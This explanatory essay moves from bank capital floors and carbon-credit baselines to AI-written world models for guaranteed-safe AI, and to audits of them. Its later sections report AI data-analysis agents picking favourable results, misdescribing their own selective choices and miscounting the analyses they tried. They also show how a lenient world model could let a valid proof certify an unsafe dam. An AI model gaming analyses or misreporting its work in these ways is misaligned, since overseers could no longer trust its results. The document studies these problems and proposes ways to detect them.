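When nobody can measure a quantity, the regulator can restrict or remove the bank's choice of value. The Basel standard now sets minimum values, called floors, for several parameters in the capital formula, such as a PD of 0.05% for company loans. Banks may no longer estimate the LGD for loans to large companies, and must use 40% for an ordinary unsecured loan.

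The LGD rule removes a valuable choice, but it also lowers the supervisors' standard value from 45%, which cuts capital by 11% at every bank that had been using it.

The PD floor prevents less understatement of risk than it seems to. With an LGD of 45%, raising a PD from 0.03% to the 0.05% floor increases the risk weight from about 14% to 20%. But a bank that files 0.05% for borrowers whose true default rate is 0.5% also satisfies the floor, and it gets a risk weight of 20% instead of 70%. That error is about as large as the one in the safest-rated German loans.

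Regulators can also change a fixed value, and banks can lobby them to do so. In March 2026 US regulators proposed lowering the standard weight for company loans from 100% to 95%, and the catch-all weight for other assets from 100% to 90% (Federal Reserve, *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework*, 2026). The first change would cut the capital required for each company loan at the standard weight by 5% without any bank changing its model. Banking and housing groups have pressed for a weight below 250% on the rights to collect mortgage payments (Wolak, *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes*, 2026).

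This lobbying is at least partly visible, since regulators publish drafts and people can object to them, but how visible is disputed. A lawsuit accuses Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, of meeting the heads of large banks in secret to shape the new rules. The allegation is unproven, and the Federal Reserve has asked the judge to dismiss the suit as premature, according to Perera (2026), in *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*.

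Fixed values also favour firms that are riskier than the fixed value assumes. If all unrated companies carry a risk weight of 100%, a loan to a firm with a PD of 5% needs the same capital as one to a firm with a PD of 0.1%. Under the Basel formula the weights would be about 150% and 30%. The riskier firm pays more interest, so a bank that wants the best return on its capital will lend to it and hold too little capital, even though it has made no modelling choice.

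### Deforestation baselines set by the registry

Verra, the carbon registry, took a similar step in November 2023, when it published VM0048, a new method for projects that prevent deforestation. Developers used to choose a reference region and forecast the forest loss themselves. Under the new method, Verra commissions an estimate of forest loss across a country or province and uses a map of deforestation risk to divide that loss among areas. Each project's share depends on its location.

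The developer can no longer choose a reference period that includes a ranching boom or compare its land with an unusually threatened region. The projects' baselines are shares of one total, so they also can't add up to more forest loss than Verra expects in the whole area, as they could when each developer made its own forecast.

But the developer still chooses the land. Suppose the map marks a million hectares as high-risk, with an expected loss of 1.6% a year. Half of it lies near roads and would lose 3%, while the other half is steep and would lose 0.2%. A developer who knows the area enrols 100,000 hectares of the steep half. At 400 tonnes of CO2 per hectare, the gap between 1.6% and 0.2% yields 560,000 credits a year even if the project doesn't reduce forest loss. California's forest owners gained from regional averages in the same way. A finer map would reduce the problem but not end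 it.

Verra also charges a fee for each credit it issues, so it gains from generous estimates, though less directly than a developer does. Its advantage is that it has to apply one estimate to everyone in a region, and rivals and critics can compare that estimate with satellite images.

### Floors on the result

Bank regulators also limit the final figure, whatever the inputs. They use two such limits:

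- The leverage ratio requires Tier 1 capital (mainly shareholders' money) of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, however safe they are.
- The output floor requires an IRB bank's risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what they would be under the standard approaches, as Regnology's *What is Basel 3.1?* explains.

Take a bank with €100 billion of loans, to which the standard approach gives an average weight of 60%. Its output floor is 72.5% of €60 billion, or €43.5 billion. Suppose it needs Tier 1 capital of 8.5% of risk-weighted assets, which is the 6% minimum plus a 2.5% buffer. The table gives its requirement for three versions of its models:

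| | Models give 45% | Models give 40% | Models give 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted assets from models | €45.0bn | €40.0bn | €30.0bn |
| Risk-weighted assets after the floor | €45.0bn | €43.5bn | €43.5bn |
| Tier 1 capital needed after the floor | €3.83bn | €3.70bn | €3.70bn |
| Tier 1 capital needed from models alone | €3.83bn | €3.40bn | €2.55bn |
| Tier 1 capital needed for the leverage ratio | €3.00bn | €3.00bn | €3.00bn |

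At 40%, the output floor binds and raises the bank's capital requirement by €0.30 billion. Going from 40% to 30% would have lowered the requirement by €0.85 billion under the models alone, but with the floor it lowers it by nothing. Without the output floor, the leverage ratio would have prevented part of that reduction by keeping the requirement at €3 billion.

Because the standard weights don't come from banks' models, a floor also limits a bias that every bank shares, which comparing banks on common test portfolios can't detect. But a bank whose models give 45% can still lower that figure to 43.5%. The output floor applies to the total, so a bank with cautious estimates in one portfolio can use optimistic ones in another. The floor also has the weaknesses of the standard approach, which lets countries give their own government's bonds a weight of zero. The leverage ratio does count those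 bonds.

### Where adoption stands

Most of Basel III, including the output floor, has applied in the EU since January 2025, with transitional rules, according to Mondaq's *Finansregulatorisk*. The floor started at 50%, is 55% in 2026 and should reach 72.5% in 2030, though some reliefs last until the end of 2032. Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, reports that risk charges would rise by 8% on average once the floor applies in full.

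One relief makes the floor depend partly on banks' own models. When a bank calculates its floor, it can give an unrated company a risk weight of 65% instead of 100% if it estimates the company's probability of default (PD) at 0.5% or less. A bank that reports a PD of 0.5% for a borrower whose true PD is 0.7% therefore lowers both its modelled figure and its floor.

German banks want the transitional rules to continue (Bankenverband, *Competitiveness in the banking sector*, 2026). Wilkes (2026), in *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*, reports that France's supervisor has asked for permanent changes, which the Finnish and Dutch supervisors are resisting. Making the relief permanent would give banks the biggest cut by 2033 of any reform option, according to Walker (2026) in *Rewriting the output floor*. The Commission has promised proposals on the floor and on the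 relief for unrated companies (Arthur Cox, *Commission communication on the competitiveness of the banking sector*), and Vasques (2026) reports that it is preparing its banking reforms for the first quarter of 2027.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, published its final Basel 3.1 rules in January 2026. They take effect on 1 January 2027, except those for internal models of market risk, which follow a year later, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA final policy on implementation of Basel 3.1 standards* (2026). The PRA had delayed the start to see what the United States would do, but kept 1 January 2030 as the date for full implementation, as MNI's *BOE* (2025) reported.

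The United States is taking another route. Its largest banks already calculate their capital requirement with both models and standard weights, and the standard result binds most of them. A 2023 draft would have added a 72.5% floor, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), but regulators have dropped it. In March 2026 they proposed ending the use of internal models for credit and operational risk, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026). On 1 December, Bowman told Congress that she expected the Federal Reserve to vote on the final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

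The proposal would keep models for market risk, with the standard result as a cap instead of a floor. Suppose a bank's model gives a requirement of 10 and the standard approach gives 20. A 72.5% floor on market risk alone would raise the requirement to 14.5, but a cap leaves it at 10. If the model gave 25, the cap would lower the requirement to 20. According to Jones Day, Michael Barr, the only Federal Reserve governor to vote against the proposal, listed the missing floor among more than 20 departures from Basel III that weaken it, and warned of an international "race to the bottom".

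### Do floors make banks take more risk?

Banks object that floors ignore differences in risk, and they are partly right. Once the output floor binds, each extra €100 million lent to an unrated company requires €6.2 million of Tier 1 capital (72.5% × 8.5%), whatever the borrower's risk. Under the models, the same loan would require €1.7 million for a company with a PD of 0.05% and €12.7 million for one with a PD of 5%.

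US regulators accepted a version of this argument when they relaxed a leverage requirement for the largest banks because they thought it discouraged low-risk business such as trading Treasury bonds, according to Infobae's *Las autoridades de Estados Unidos aprueban la reforma de capital* (2026). The Financial Express' *EU weighing new powers to ease duplicated capital rules for banks* (2026) reports that the head of Spain's banking association has said European banks could lend over €2 trillion more under simpler rules. That figure comes from an interested party and covers far more than the floor.

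This incentive has a limit, which partly answers the objection. As a bank adds risky loans, its modelled total rises, and once that total passes the floor, it sets the capital requirement again. Until then, the bank can still replace some safe loans with riskier ones, so the floor does some harm, though a limited amount.

Sensitivity to risk is only useful if the estimates are right. The PRA defends the floor as a way to put banks on a more equal footing, and in PRA's *PS1/26* (2026) it cites the Basel Committee's concern about a "worrying degree of variability" in risk weights. The German banks' PDs were furthest off for the borrowers they rated safest, and the floor raises capital most on loans to those borrowers. Those banks could still use their models to choose and price loans. On balance, the evidence favours using models with a floor over using models or fixed weights alone, though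 it doesn't show that 72.5% is the right level.

### Which checks catch which assumptions?

In the table, "catches" means the check normally exposes the effect of a selective choice or removes the choice, and "partly" means whether it does so depends on the case. The ratings are judgements based on the cases above, not measured detection rates.

| Check | Data window | Parameter estimate | Excluded scenario | Simplification | Reason |
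|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the firm's file | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Exposes a bad reason, but not the versions the firm discarded |
| Common test portfolios | Partly | Partly | Misses | Partly | Reveal outliers, but not what all firms leave out |
| On-site inspection | Catches | Partly | Partly | Partly | Inspectors can use the full records, but a firm may keep a choice it can defend |
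| Regulator's own model | Catches | Partly | Partly | Partly | Uses other data, but may share default values and lists of events |
| Sensitivity analysis | Catches | Catches | Misses | Partly | Shows the effect of whatever an analyst can vary, and nothing beyond it |
| Sensitivity auditing | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Can find unwritten assumptions, if the auditor thinks of them |
| Backtest, frequent events | Catches | Catches | Misses | Catches | Scores the result whatever produced it, but a rare event seldom falls within the test |
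| Backtest, rare events | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Too few events to tell a good forecast from a bad one |
| Direct measurement | Catches | Catches | Partly | Catches | Replaces the estimate, but only under the conditions of the test |
| Fixed values | Catches | Catches | Misses | Misses | Remove the firm's choice of value, but are themselves crude and may be too generous |
| Floors on the result | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Limit the total bias from any source without showing where it came from |

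## What assumptions does an AI choose when it writes a world model?

People built all the models discussed so far, but AI systems can now write models too, and one proposal for keeping powerful AI safe would rely on them. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that testing can find dangerous behaviour but can't rule it out. Testers spent months on ChatGPT, for example, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They think the developer of a risky AI system should have to show that the chance of harm is below a stated limit, as an aircraft maker or a nuclear operator does.

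The developer's evidence would have three parts:

- World model: a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- Safety specification: a formal statement of which effects are acceptable.
- Verifier: a procedure that proves that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or puts a reliable limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The world model for an AI that operates a dam's gates would describe floods, water levels and gate failures. The specification might require that water flow over the top of the dam less than once in 10,000 years. The verifier would check whether the AI's way of operating the gates keeps the risk below that limit.

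Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check one, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. Such code can't check whether floods come as often as the world model assumes. Because a proof holds only inside the model, the approach moves trust from the AI that found the proof to whoever wrote the model.

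A world model is self-supplied, like a bank's PD model, if the developer who supplies it also needs the proof to get its system approved. This is true even if an AI writes the world model.

### Ranking the sources of a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways to get a world model by how much safety each would give if it worked. The examples in the dam column are invented.

| Level | World model | For the dam |
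|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | An AI learns from past gate operations, and nobody writes down what it assumes about floods |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | A neural network predicts water levels |
| 2 | A machine-learned system that generates cause-and-effect models, which people test against models by human experts | The AI proposes many flood models, and engineers check that it gives enough weight to the published ones |
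| 3 | Cause-and-effect models, perhaps AI-written, that human experts audit in full | Flood experts and gate engineers check every line |
| 4 | A model with a proof that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics | A proof links the model to the physics of water and steel |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | Probably no useful claim about a dam qualifies |

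Engineers have written world models by hand for aircraft controllers, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect this approach to give the best understanding of a model's assumptions. But they doubt that people could write one by hand for an AI that deals with an economy or an ecosystem. They suggest, among other options, having language models write probabilistic programs, which are code that describes events involving chance. People can often read such code, and the AI does most of the work of building the model. They place this method at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly someone audits the result.

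Even Level 4 leaves some choices open. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that also depends on facts about human cells, which people have to infer from data. Similarly, the laws of fluid motion don't determine how often a large flood will reach the dam, so someone still has to choose which records to use to estimate it.

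### A valid proof about a doubtful dam

Suppose an AI writes a world model for a dam and proves that water will overtop it less than once in 10,000 years, which means a yearly risk below 0.0001. The dam has two gates, and either one can release a flood by itself. The risk is

yearly risk = f × [s × q + ((1 − s) × q)²]

Here f is the yearly chance of a flood that needs the gates, q is the chance that a given gate fails to open, and s is the share of gate failures that have a common cause and stop both gates. The term s × q covers those shared failures, and the squared term covers two separate failures in the same flood.

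The AI first assumes a flood chance of 0.01, a gate failure chance of 0.01 and no shared failures. This gives a risk of 0.01 × 0.01², or 0.000001, which is a hundredth of the limit. Each further row of the table changes one more assumption.

| Change | f | q | s | Yearly risk | Overtops about once in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 years |
| The gates share some failures | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10% | 0.000011 | 93,000 years |
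| Longer flood record | 0.05 | 0.01 | 10% | 0.000054 | 18,500 years |
| Higher gate failure rate | 0.05 | 0.03 | 10% | 0.00019 | 5,400 years |

An engineer could defend any of these values. The gates have separate motors but a common power supply. The river gauge has recorded one large flood in 100 years, but town chronicles describe seven more in the 60 years before that, which makes 8 in 160 years. The manufacturer's tests show a gate failing 1% of the time, and maintenance logs from similar dams suggest 3%.

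A verifier would find no mistake in any row. It would prove that the dam meets the specification in the first three rows and violates it in the last, and each proof would be valid for its own model.

The dam fails certification only when all three changes are made together. Any one change alone gives a risk of at most 0.000011, and any two give at most 0.000054. The AI would therefore keep its certificate in seven of the eight combinations, and a reviewer who tested the assumptions one at a time would think the risk was at most a ninth of the limit.

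The three changes concern a simplification, a data window and a parameter estimate. The AI could also leave out a scenario, such as a landslide into the reservoir that sends a wave over the dam whatever the gates do. If that would happen once in 5,000 years, it would add 0.0002 to the risk, enough to exceed the limit even with the AI's original values.

### Putting the doubts into the model

Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to express uncertainty rather than give a single confident value for everything. If someone can assign probabilities to the alternatives (Bayesian uncertainty), the verifier can average over them. Where nobody can (Knightian uncertainty), the model can list the possibilities, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for every one. They suggest such lists for human behaviour because they doubt that any model of people could be both accurate and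 readable.

Whether the dam passes depends on which treatment is used. If the AI gives each of the eight combinations the same probability, the average risk is 0.000044, which is within the limit. If the verifier must show that the dam is safe in all eight, the proof fails. Neither treatment accounts for the landslide unless someone adds it to the model.

They also give a formula for the chance that the model itself is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least

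(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the dam's model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong on any given day. Over a year, the formula allows a failure probability of up to 0.00037, which is more than the limit. The dam won't always overtop when the model is wrong, so the true risk may be much lower. But someone still has to supply ε, and no flood record can show that a model is wrong on only one day in a million.

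Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a real advantage, since anyone who opens the dam model can see that s is zero, which would be very hard to find out from a neural network. But if the model leaves out a landslide, no line in it shows the omission, and even an explicit value can go unquestioned, as the clean-up defaults at Indian Point did for years.

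They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity must live in a world predictable enough to model. That may be right, but it shows only that an accurate model is possible, not that the AI would write it down when asked.

Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, accepts a similar limit in a more modest design. AI agents can only propose actions, and a central program rejects any proposal that would break a declared rule, such as a spending cap of $100,000. Sterling proves that the rules hold even if the agents hallucinate or are manipulated, but states that the guarantee excludes badly written rules, which the system would still enforce. Sterling also recommends having a language model derive the rules from an expert's formal description of the field, so an AI would help write the part the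 proof doesn't cover.

### How closely do AI-written worlds match the intended ones?

In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) had language models write the rules of small simulated worlds as code, including a hospital triage queue and a software team's backlog. Their software accepts a program if it has the right form, runs in isolation and never breaks the declared constraints in a set of trial states. On three worlds with known rules, the accepted programs were exact in all 24 simulations of 20 steps. An AI can therefore write an accurate world model when the world is small and someone has stated its rules in plain language.

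"Verified" here means that the program runs and respects the constraints. The researchers say it doesn't mean the rules are right. When they switched to a much weaker language model, the checks accepted every program, but none followed the true rules in every branch. Schwoebel works for Quome, the company behind the software, so the reported successes deserve more caution than the admission that verified rules can be wrong.

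Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, more systematically measured the difference between a world model that runs and one that is right. They asked five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to turn written descriptions into formal games. A formal game lists the players, the possible states of the world, the actions, the chance of moving from one state to another and what each player can observe. The researchers wrote their own reference versions of nine small games and had each language model write each game three times, which produced 135 world models.

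Of these, 134 passed a strict mechanical check that the model could run and was internally consistent. Only 28 matched the reference exactly, even after the researchers allowed for different names and orderings. They also scored the overlap from 0 to 1, combining the share of the reference that the AI reproduced with the share of the AI's model that the reference justified. The average score was 0.37 and the median was 0.18.

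In the games, the language models mostly added things. One description ruled out inventing new bids, but Claude Opus 5 used four bid levels where the reference had two, and its model grew to 101 states. In more open-ended situations, four of the five language models mostly left things out and reproduced only 21% to 38% of the expected features. Omissions are more worrying for safety, as in the example of the hypothetical nuclear operator whose table left out the flood.

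The language models also differed in whether they included chance. In the open-ended situations, 10 of Claude Opus 5's 11 valid world models contained random events, compared with 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 11. An AI that left chance out of the dam model could assume that the gates always open, and the verifier would then correctly prove that the risk in that model is zero.

Even a place name could change the world model. Djaffal and colleagues gave the language models some scenarios twice, once with the country named and once without. In one scenario, Llama 3.3 built a world with 8 states under the label "India" and 16 under "USA (Native American)". The researchers ran each version only once per language model, so some differences may be due to chance. They also don't claim to have shown that the changes were unjustified.

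A model that doesn't match the reference may still be valid. Djaffal and colleagues say that several formal versions of one situation may be reasonable, and their score penalises a valid model that divides the states more finely than the reference does. Agreement varied more between games than between language models, which suggests that some descriptions leave more room for interpretation. The 107 mismatches are therefore more like the differences among human analysts in the red-card study than a count of errors. The researchers didn't test whether the mismatches would change the decisions of an AI that planned with these models.

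For an auditor, the more important result is that the mechanical check accepted nearly all of these different worlds, so it couldn't help to choose between them. Repeating a request widened the choice further, so a developer who wanted a range of models to pick from would only have to ask again. Only 4 of the 45 combinations of language model and game matched the reference all three times, despite identical instructions and a setting meant to minimise randomness.

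### AI analysts with a belief to defend

The game study can't show whether a preferred result influences an AI's choices, because the study had no preferred result. Experiments with AI data analysts come closer, since researchers can change what they tell the AI while keeping the data and question the same.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents four disputed questions, including whether coffee affects health and whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Each agent's instructions included a short paragraph stating a belief, and other agents received the opposing belief. The instructions told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and told none to look for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, could see its earlier results throughout, and then chose one of the 100 models to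 report.

Agents with opposing beliefs reported different, often opposite, results on all four questions. On the immigration question, a smaller gap remained after the researchers scrambled the data to remove any real effect. The two sides' results were nearly identical in the first round but diverged as the agents saw more results, and the final choice widened the gap.

The agents' notes show how this happened. Two agents with opposing beliefs got almost the same negative estimate from a simple analysis. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted the estimate and planned to control for them. Either response is reasonable, but a bank's estimates of default probability drift downward in the same way when an analyst rechecks only the high ones.

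An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and its pass rate didn't differ significantly between the two sides. Miao and colleagues also had three people with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field review 40 of the reports, and a majority passed 31 (78%). The human reviewers agreed only weakly with one another, so their votes don't establish that the 31 were sound. All the reviewers read a summary about as detailed as a published paper's, which wouldn't have included the 99 models the agent fitted but didn't report.

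On immigration, the gap between the agents was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. Auspurg and Brüderl dispute the human figure, which makes the comparison shaky, but their dispute doesn't affect the agents' own gap. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. A bank that could search at that price would get k = 100 for less than two dollars, although 100 models by one agent are far from independent draws.

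Two other experiments found that stating a belief alone had much less effect. Bertran and colleagues ran nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets, with instructions that ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging the AI to search for supporting results. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these two extremes, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference. An AI auditor that could see the full record of each run rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest encouragement and 21% of those with the sceptical instructions. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it.

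Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the immigration question to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and ran each one 20 times per set of instructions. Telling the agents that they believed immigration reduced support for social policies had no detectable effect on their average estimates or conclusions. The researchers then told them to select the defensible results that best fitted that hypothesis. Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, though its estimates barely changed. Codex did so in only 5 runs, up from 3.

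Claude Code mostly reached a conclusion of support by not saying in advance what would count as support. When it was instructed to select, 12 of its 20 plans had no explicit rule for reaching a conclusion, and at least 10 of those 12 runs ended in support.

A guaranteed-safe design would close off this route if someone other than the AI writes the specification, because the limit is then fixed beforehand and the verifier checks whether the model meets it. The AI could still get a favourable answer by changing the world model, which corresponds to the estimates in these experiments. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents hardly moved their estimates, which is mildly reassuring, but Miao and colleagues' agents did move theirs.

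The difference may come from the procedure. Miao and colleagues' agents saw each round's results before planning the next, and had to end up with a single model. An AI that rewrites its world model each time a proof fails would work in much the same way.

### Biased or just careless?

All these experiments concern statistics or small games. Nobody seems to have shown an AI distorting the world model of a safety-critical system, such as a dam or reactor, to make a proof succeed. In the data experiments, the researchers supplied the belief or the instruction, so the results show that people can steer an AI's choices, but not that an AI will favour approval without being prompted. Few developers would tell an AI to write a lenient model, but telling it "we need this certified by Friday" might have some of the same effect.

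Careless error could also explain much of what an auditor might find. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, ran Codex 100 times on each of 11 datasets, and another 100 times after shuffling the data to destroy any real pattern. They also varied details that shouldn't matter, such as column names. In 6 of the 11 datasets, the runs taken together gave no good support for answering "yes" to the research question, although a single run might have. Codex's stated confidence was a poor guide to how stable its answers were. Some of its errors did resemble selection, because it tended to rely on the most favourable test without being told to.

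As with the banks' estimates of default probability, errors that mostly favoured getting the certificate would suggest more than carelessness. But none of these studies measured the direction of errors in a safety calculation. A test like Behn and colleagues' comparison of German banks would involve asking the same AI to model the same dam many times, with a certificate depending on the result in only half the runs.

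Repeated attempts can also bias careless errors towards certification. Suppose the dam violates the limit, and each new draft of the world model has an independent 10% chance of containing a mistake that makes the dam look safe. The developer sends each draft to the verifier and asks the AI for another whenever the proof fails. After 20 drafts, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, even if neither the developer nor the AI chose an assumption to make the proof succeed.

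## How can the assumptions in an AI-written world model be audited?

An auditor who has the same AI, instructions and files can repeat a modelling job a hundred times, change one thing in half of the runs and see what else changes. This works because an AI starts each session with no memory of the last one, unless its software saves notes for it. A regulator who suspects that a bank's analyst leaned towards low default estimates can't run the same test, because the analyst would remember the loans. The researchers who found low estimates at German banks could test for a motive only because supervisors there happened to approve the banks' models in stages.

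Two research groups have used this to study AI data analysts. Nobody seems to have applied either group's method to the world model of a safety-critical system.

### How unusual is the reported result?

Miao and colleagues, whose agents reached opposite conclusions when they started from opposite beliefs, propose a measure called the m-value (short for "multiverse value"). It is the chance that another defensible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. If t is the reported result,

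m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result ≤ t) and (share of analyses with a result ≥ t)

The factor of 2 allows for extreme results in either direction. The m-value is calculated by varying the analysis while keeping the data fixed, whereas an ordinary p-value measures how often chance in the data would produce such a result under a fixed analysis.

Nobody can list every defensible analysis, so the researchers estimate the shares with AI agents:

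1. An AI writes short descriptions of researchers with opposing beliefs, plus a neutral one.
2. Twenty agents per description analyse the data, and software records every model they fit, including those they would never have reported.
3. Reviewing agents discard the models that contain serious errors.
4. The researchers count how many of the remaining models give a result as extreme as the reported one.

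This left 4,392 models for the question of whether immigration reduces support for welfare, and cost about $100. Miao and colleagues then compared the models with 897 analyses by 42 human teams. If the human analyses had been typical of the set, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. One team's estimate was 12 standard errors below zero, which an ordinary test would treat as overwhelming evidence, but its m-value was 0.03.

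Suppose an auditor collects 200 defensible drafts of the dam's world model, and only three give a yearly risk as low as the developer's 0.000001. The m-value is 2 × 3/200, or 0.03, so the developer's figure is unusually favourable. Suppose the auditor then adds 100 drafts by AIs that believe modern dams hardly ever fail, and 40 of these give a risk as low as the developer's. The m-value rises to 2 × 43/300, or 0.29, although neither the dam nor the developer's model has changed. The auditor would therefore have to choose the mix of beliefs among the AIs writing the drafts before seeing the developer's figure, and the developer should have no say in that choice.

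Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the value depends on the agents, personas and instructions. They found that it barely changed when they rebuilt the set with another company's agent, which agreed with the original on 93% of the classifications at the 0.05 threshold. But personas may have less effect on newer agents. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) repeated the immigration experiment and found nearly the same gap between the two sides with the original AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but almost no gap with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. If personas no longer affect the agents' results, a set built with these agents could be narrower than the real range of expert opinion.

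A low m-value also doesn't show that a result is wrong, since the only engineer to notice that the gates share a power supply would get a low m-value. And if nearly every AI makes the same optimistic assumption, an optimistic result will look typical.

### How much does the result drive the choice?

Gunsilius and colleagues measure selective choice more directly, by estimating whether an agent would have picked the same analysis had the data made it look less impressive. They call their measure the selection multiplier:

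λ = P(agent picks this analysis, given that its p-value is p or lower) ÷ P(agent picks this analysis)

corrected p-value = λ × p

Here p is the p-value the agent reported. If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the result, λ is 1 and the p-value needs no correction. If the agent picks the analysis twice as often when its result looks this good, λ is 2 and the reported p-value overstates the evidence by a factor of 2.

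The method estimates λ as follows:

1. The agent analyses the full data, reports a p-value and leaves behind the program that computed it.
2. Software draws many smaller random samples from the data and runs that program on each. This is cheap, because it doesn't involve the agent.
3. The software sorts the samples into a favourable group, where the p-value is at or below the original, and an unfavourable group.
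4. Fresh copies of the agent, with the original instructions, analyse samples from both groups. Nothing in their files reveals that this is a rerun.
5. Once each copy has committed to an analysis, it compares its choice with the original one and reports whether they match.

If the copies pick the original analysis in a share a₁ of the favourable samples and a₀ of the unfavourable ones,

corrected p-value = p × a₁ ÷ (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀)

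The researchers tried this on the dataset that David Card and Alan Krueger used in 1994 to study how a higher minimum wage affected jobs at 410 fast-food restaurants. They asked GPT-6-Luna for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. It reported that the wage increase had raised employment by about three workers per restaurant (p = 0.025). In the reruns, it picked the same analysis in 12.6% of the favourable samples and 7.2% of the others. The corrected p-value is 0.025 × 0.126 ÷ (0.025 × 0.126 + 0.975 × 0.072), or 0.043, which is 1.72 times the original.

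This is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but correcting for the limited number of reruns could raise it to as much as 0.052.

Selection was much stronger when the instructions were looser. The researchers invented data from 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect, and asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". A test chosen in advance would report a significant effect about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect in 54% of the trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. The researchers reran only GPT-6-Luna on these data. The correction lowered its rate to 5.1%, and the median multiplier was about 19.

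The correction makes real effects harder to detect. When the researchers gave the programme a modest real effect, a test chosen in advance detected it 79% of the time, compared with 50% for the corrected test.

An agent's own account of its choices is a poor substitute for reruns. In the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna described trying several outcomes as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". But the multiplier for the analysis it chose was 2.42, meaning the agent was more likely to report that analysis when the data favoured it. The result was still ordinary among the alternatives, with an m-value of 0.23.

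Agents also can't reliably count the alternative analyses they have tried. GPT-6.1-Sol once listed 26 analyses it had tried on the restaurant data and adjusted its p-value for them, raising it from 0.027 to 0.70. But when it repeated the job on samples of the data, the number it listed ranged from 6 to 194.

The multiplier can't be applied directly to the dam. It requires many independent records, such as data on separate restaurants, and Gunsilius and colleagues exclude time series, in which one observation can depend on the last. A river has only one sequence of floods. With 8 large floods in 160 years, a random quarter of the years would contain two on average, too few for a reliable estimate. A world model also produces a bound on risk rather than a p-value. But an auditor can still rerun the modeller and check whether it makes a choice more often when the result is favourable.

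### Hiding the safety limit

An auditor could hide the safety limit from the AI in some runs, though this method has not been tested. In every run, the auditor would give the AI the same river gauge data, town chronicles, gate tests and maintenance logs, and ask it to model the risk that water will overtop the dam. In half of the runs, chosen at random, the auditor would also tell the AI that the dam needs a risk below 0.0001 a year to be certified. The auditor would then compare the risk bounds from the two groups.

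Suppose 30 of 50 drafts (60%) fall below the limit when the AI can't see it, and 44 of 50 (88%) do when it can. This gap of 28 percentage points is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Reliably detecting a 10-point gap would take about 350 runs of each kind. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, 700 runs would cost about $1,200, though a dam model would probably take an AI longer than a regression.

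The auditor should also check whether the risk bounds cluster just under the limit. In the reruns on the restaurant data, the reported p-values bunched just below 0.05. If the risks in an AI's world models bunch just below 0.0001 only when the AI knows that limit, that would be a similar warning sign.

An auditor can test whether the limit is biasing the estimate by varying it, giving some runs a limit of 1 in 1,000, some 1 in 10,000 and some 1 in 100,000. A developer could object that the limit is useful information, because an engineer who learns that a dam is close to it may reasonably work harder on the details, and that could move the estimate in either direction. But while extra care might make the models more detailed as the limit gets stricter, it's hard to see why it would lower the estimated risk.

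The auditor could also vary the evidence instead of the limit. The real chronicles describe seven large floods in 60 years, which raises the estimated yearly chance from 0.01 to 0.05. The auditor could give some runs an invented chronicle with no floods, which would lower the estimate from 0.01 to about 0.006. A modeller who judges chronicles by their reliability should use both versions about equally often. If the AI uses the reassuring chronicle in 80% of the runs that include it, and the alarming one in only 30%, it is choosing its data window based on the result.

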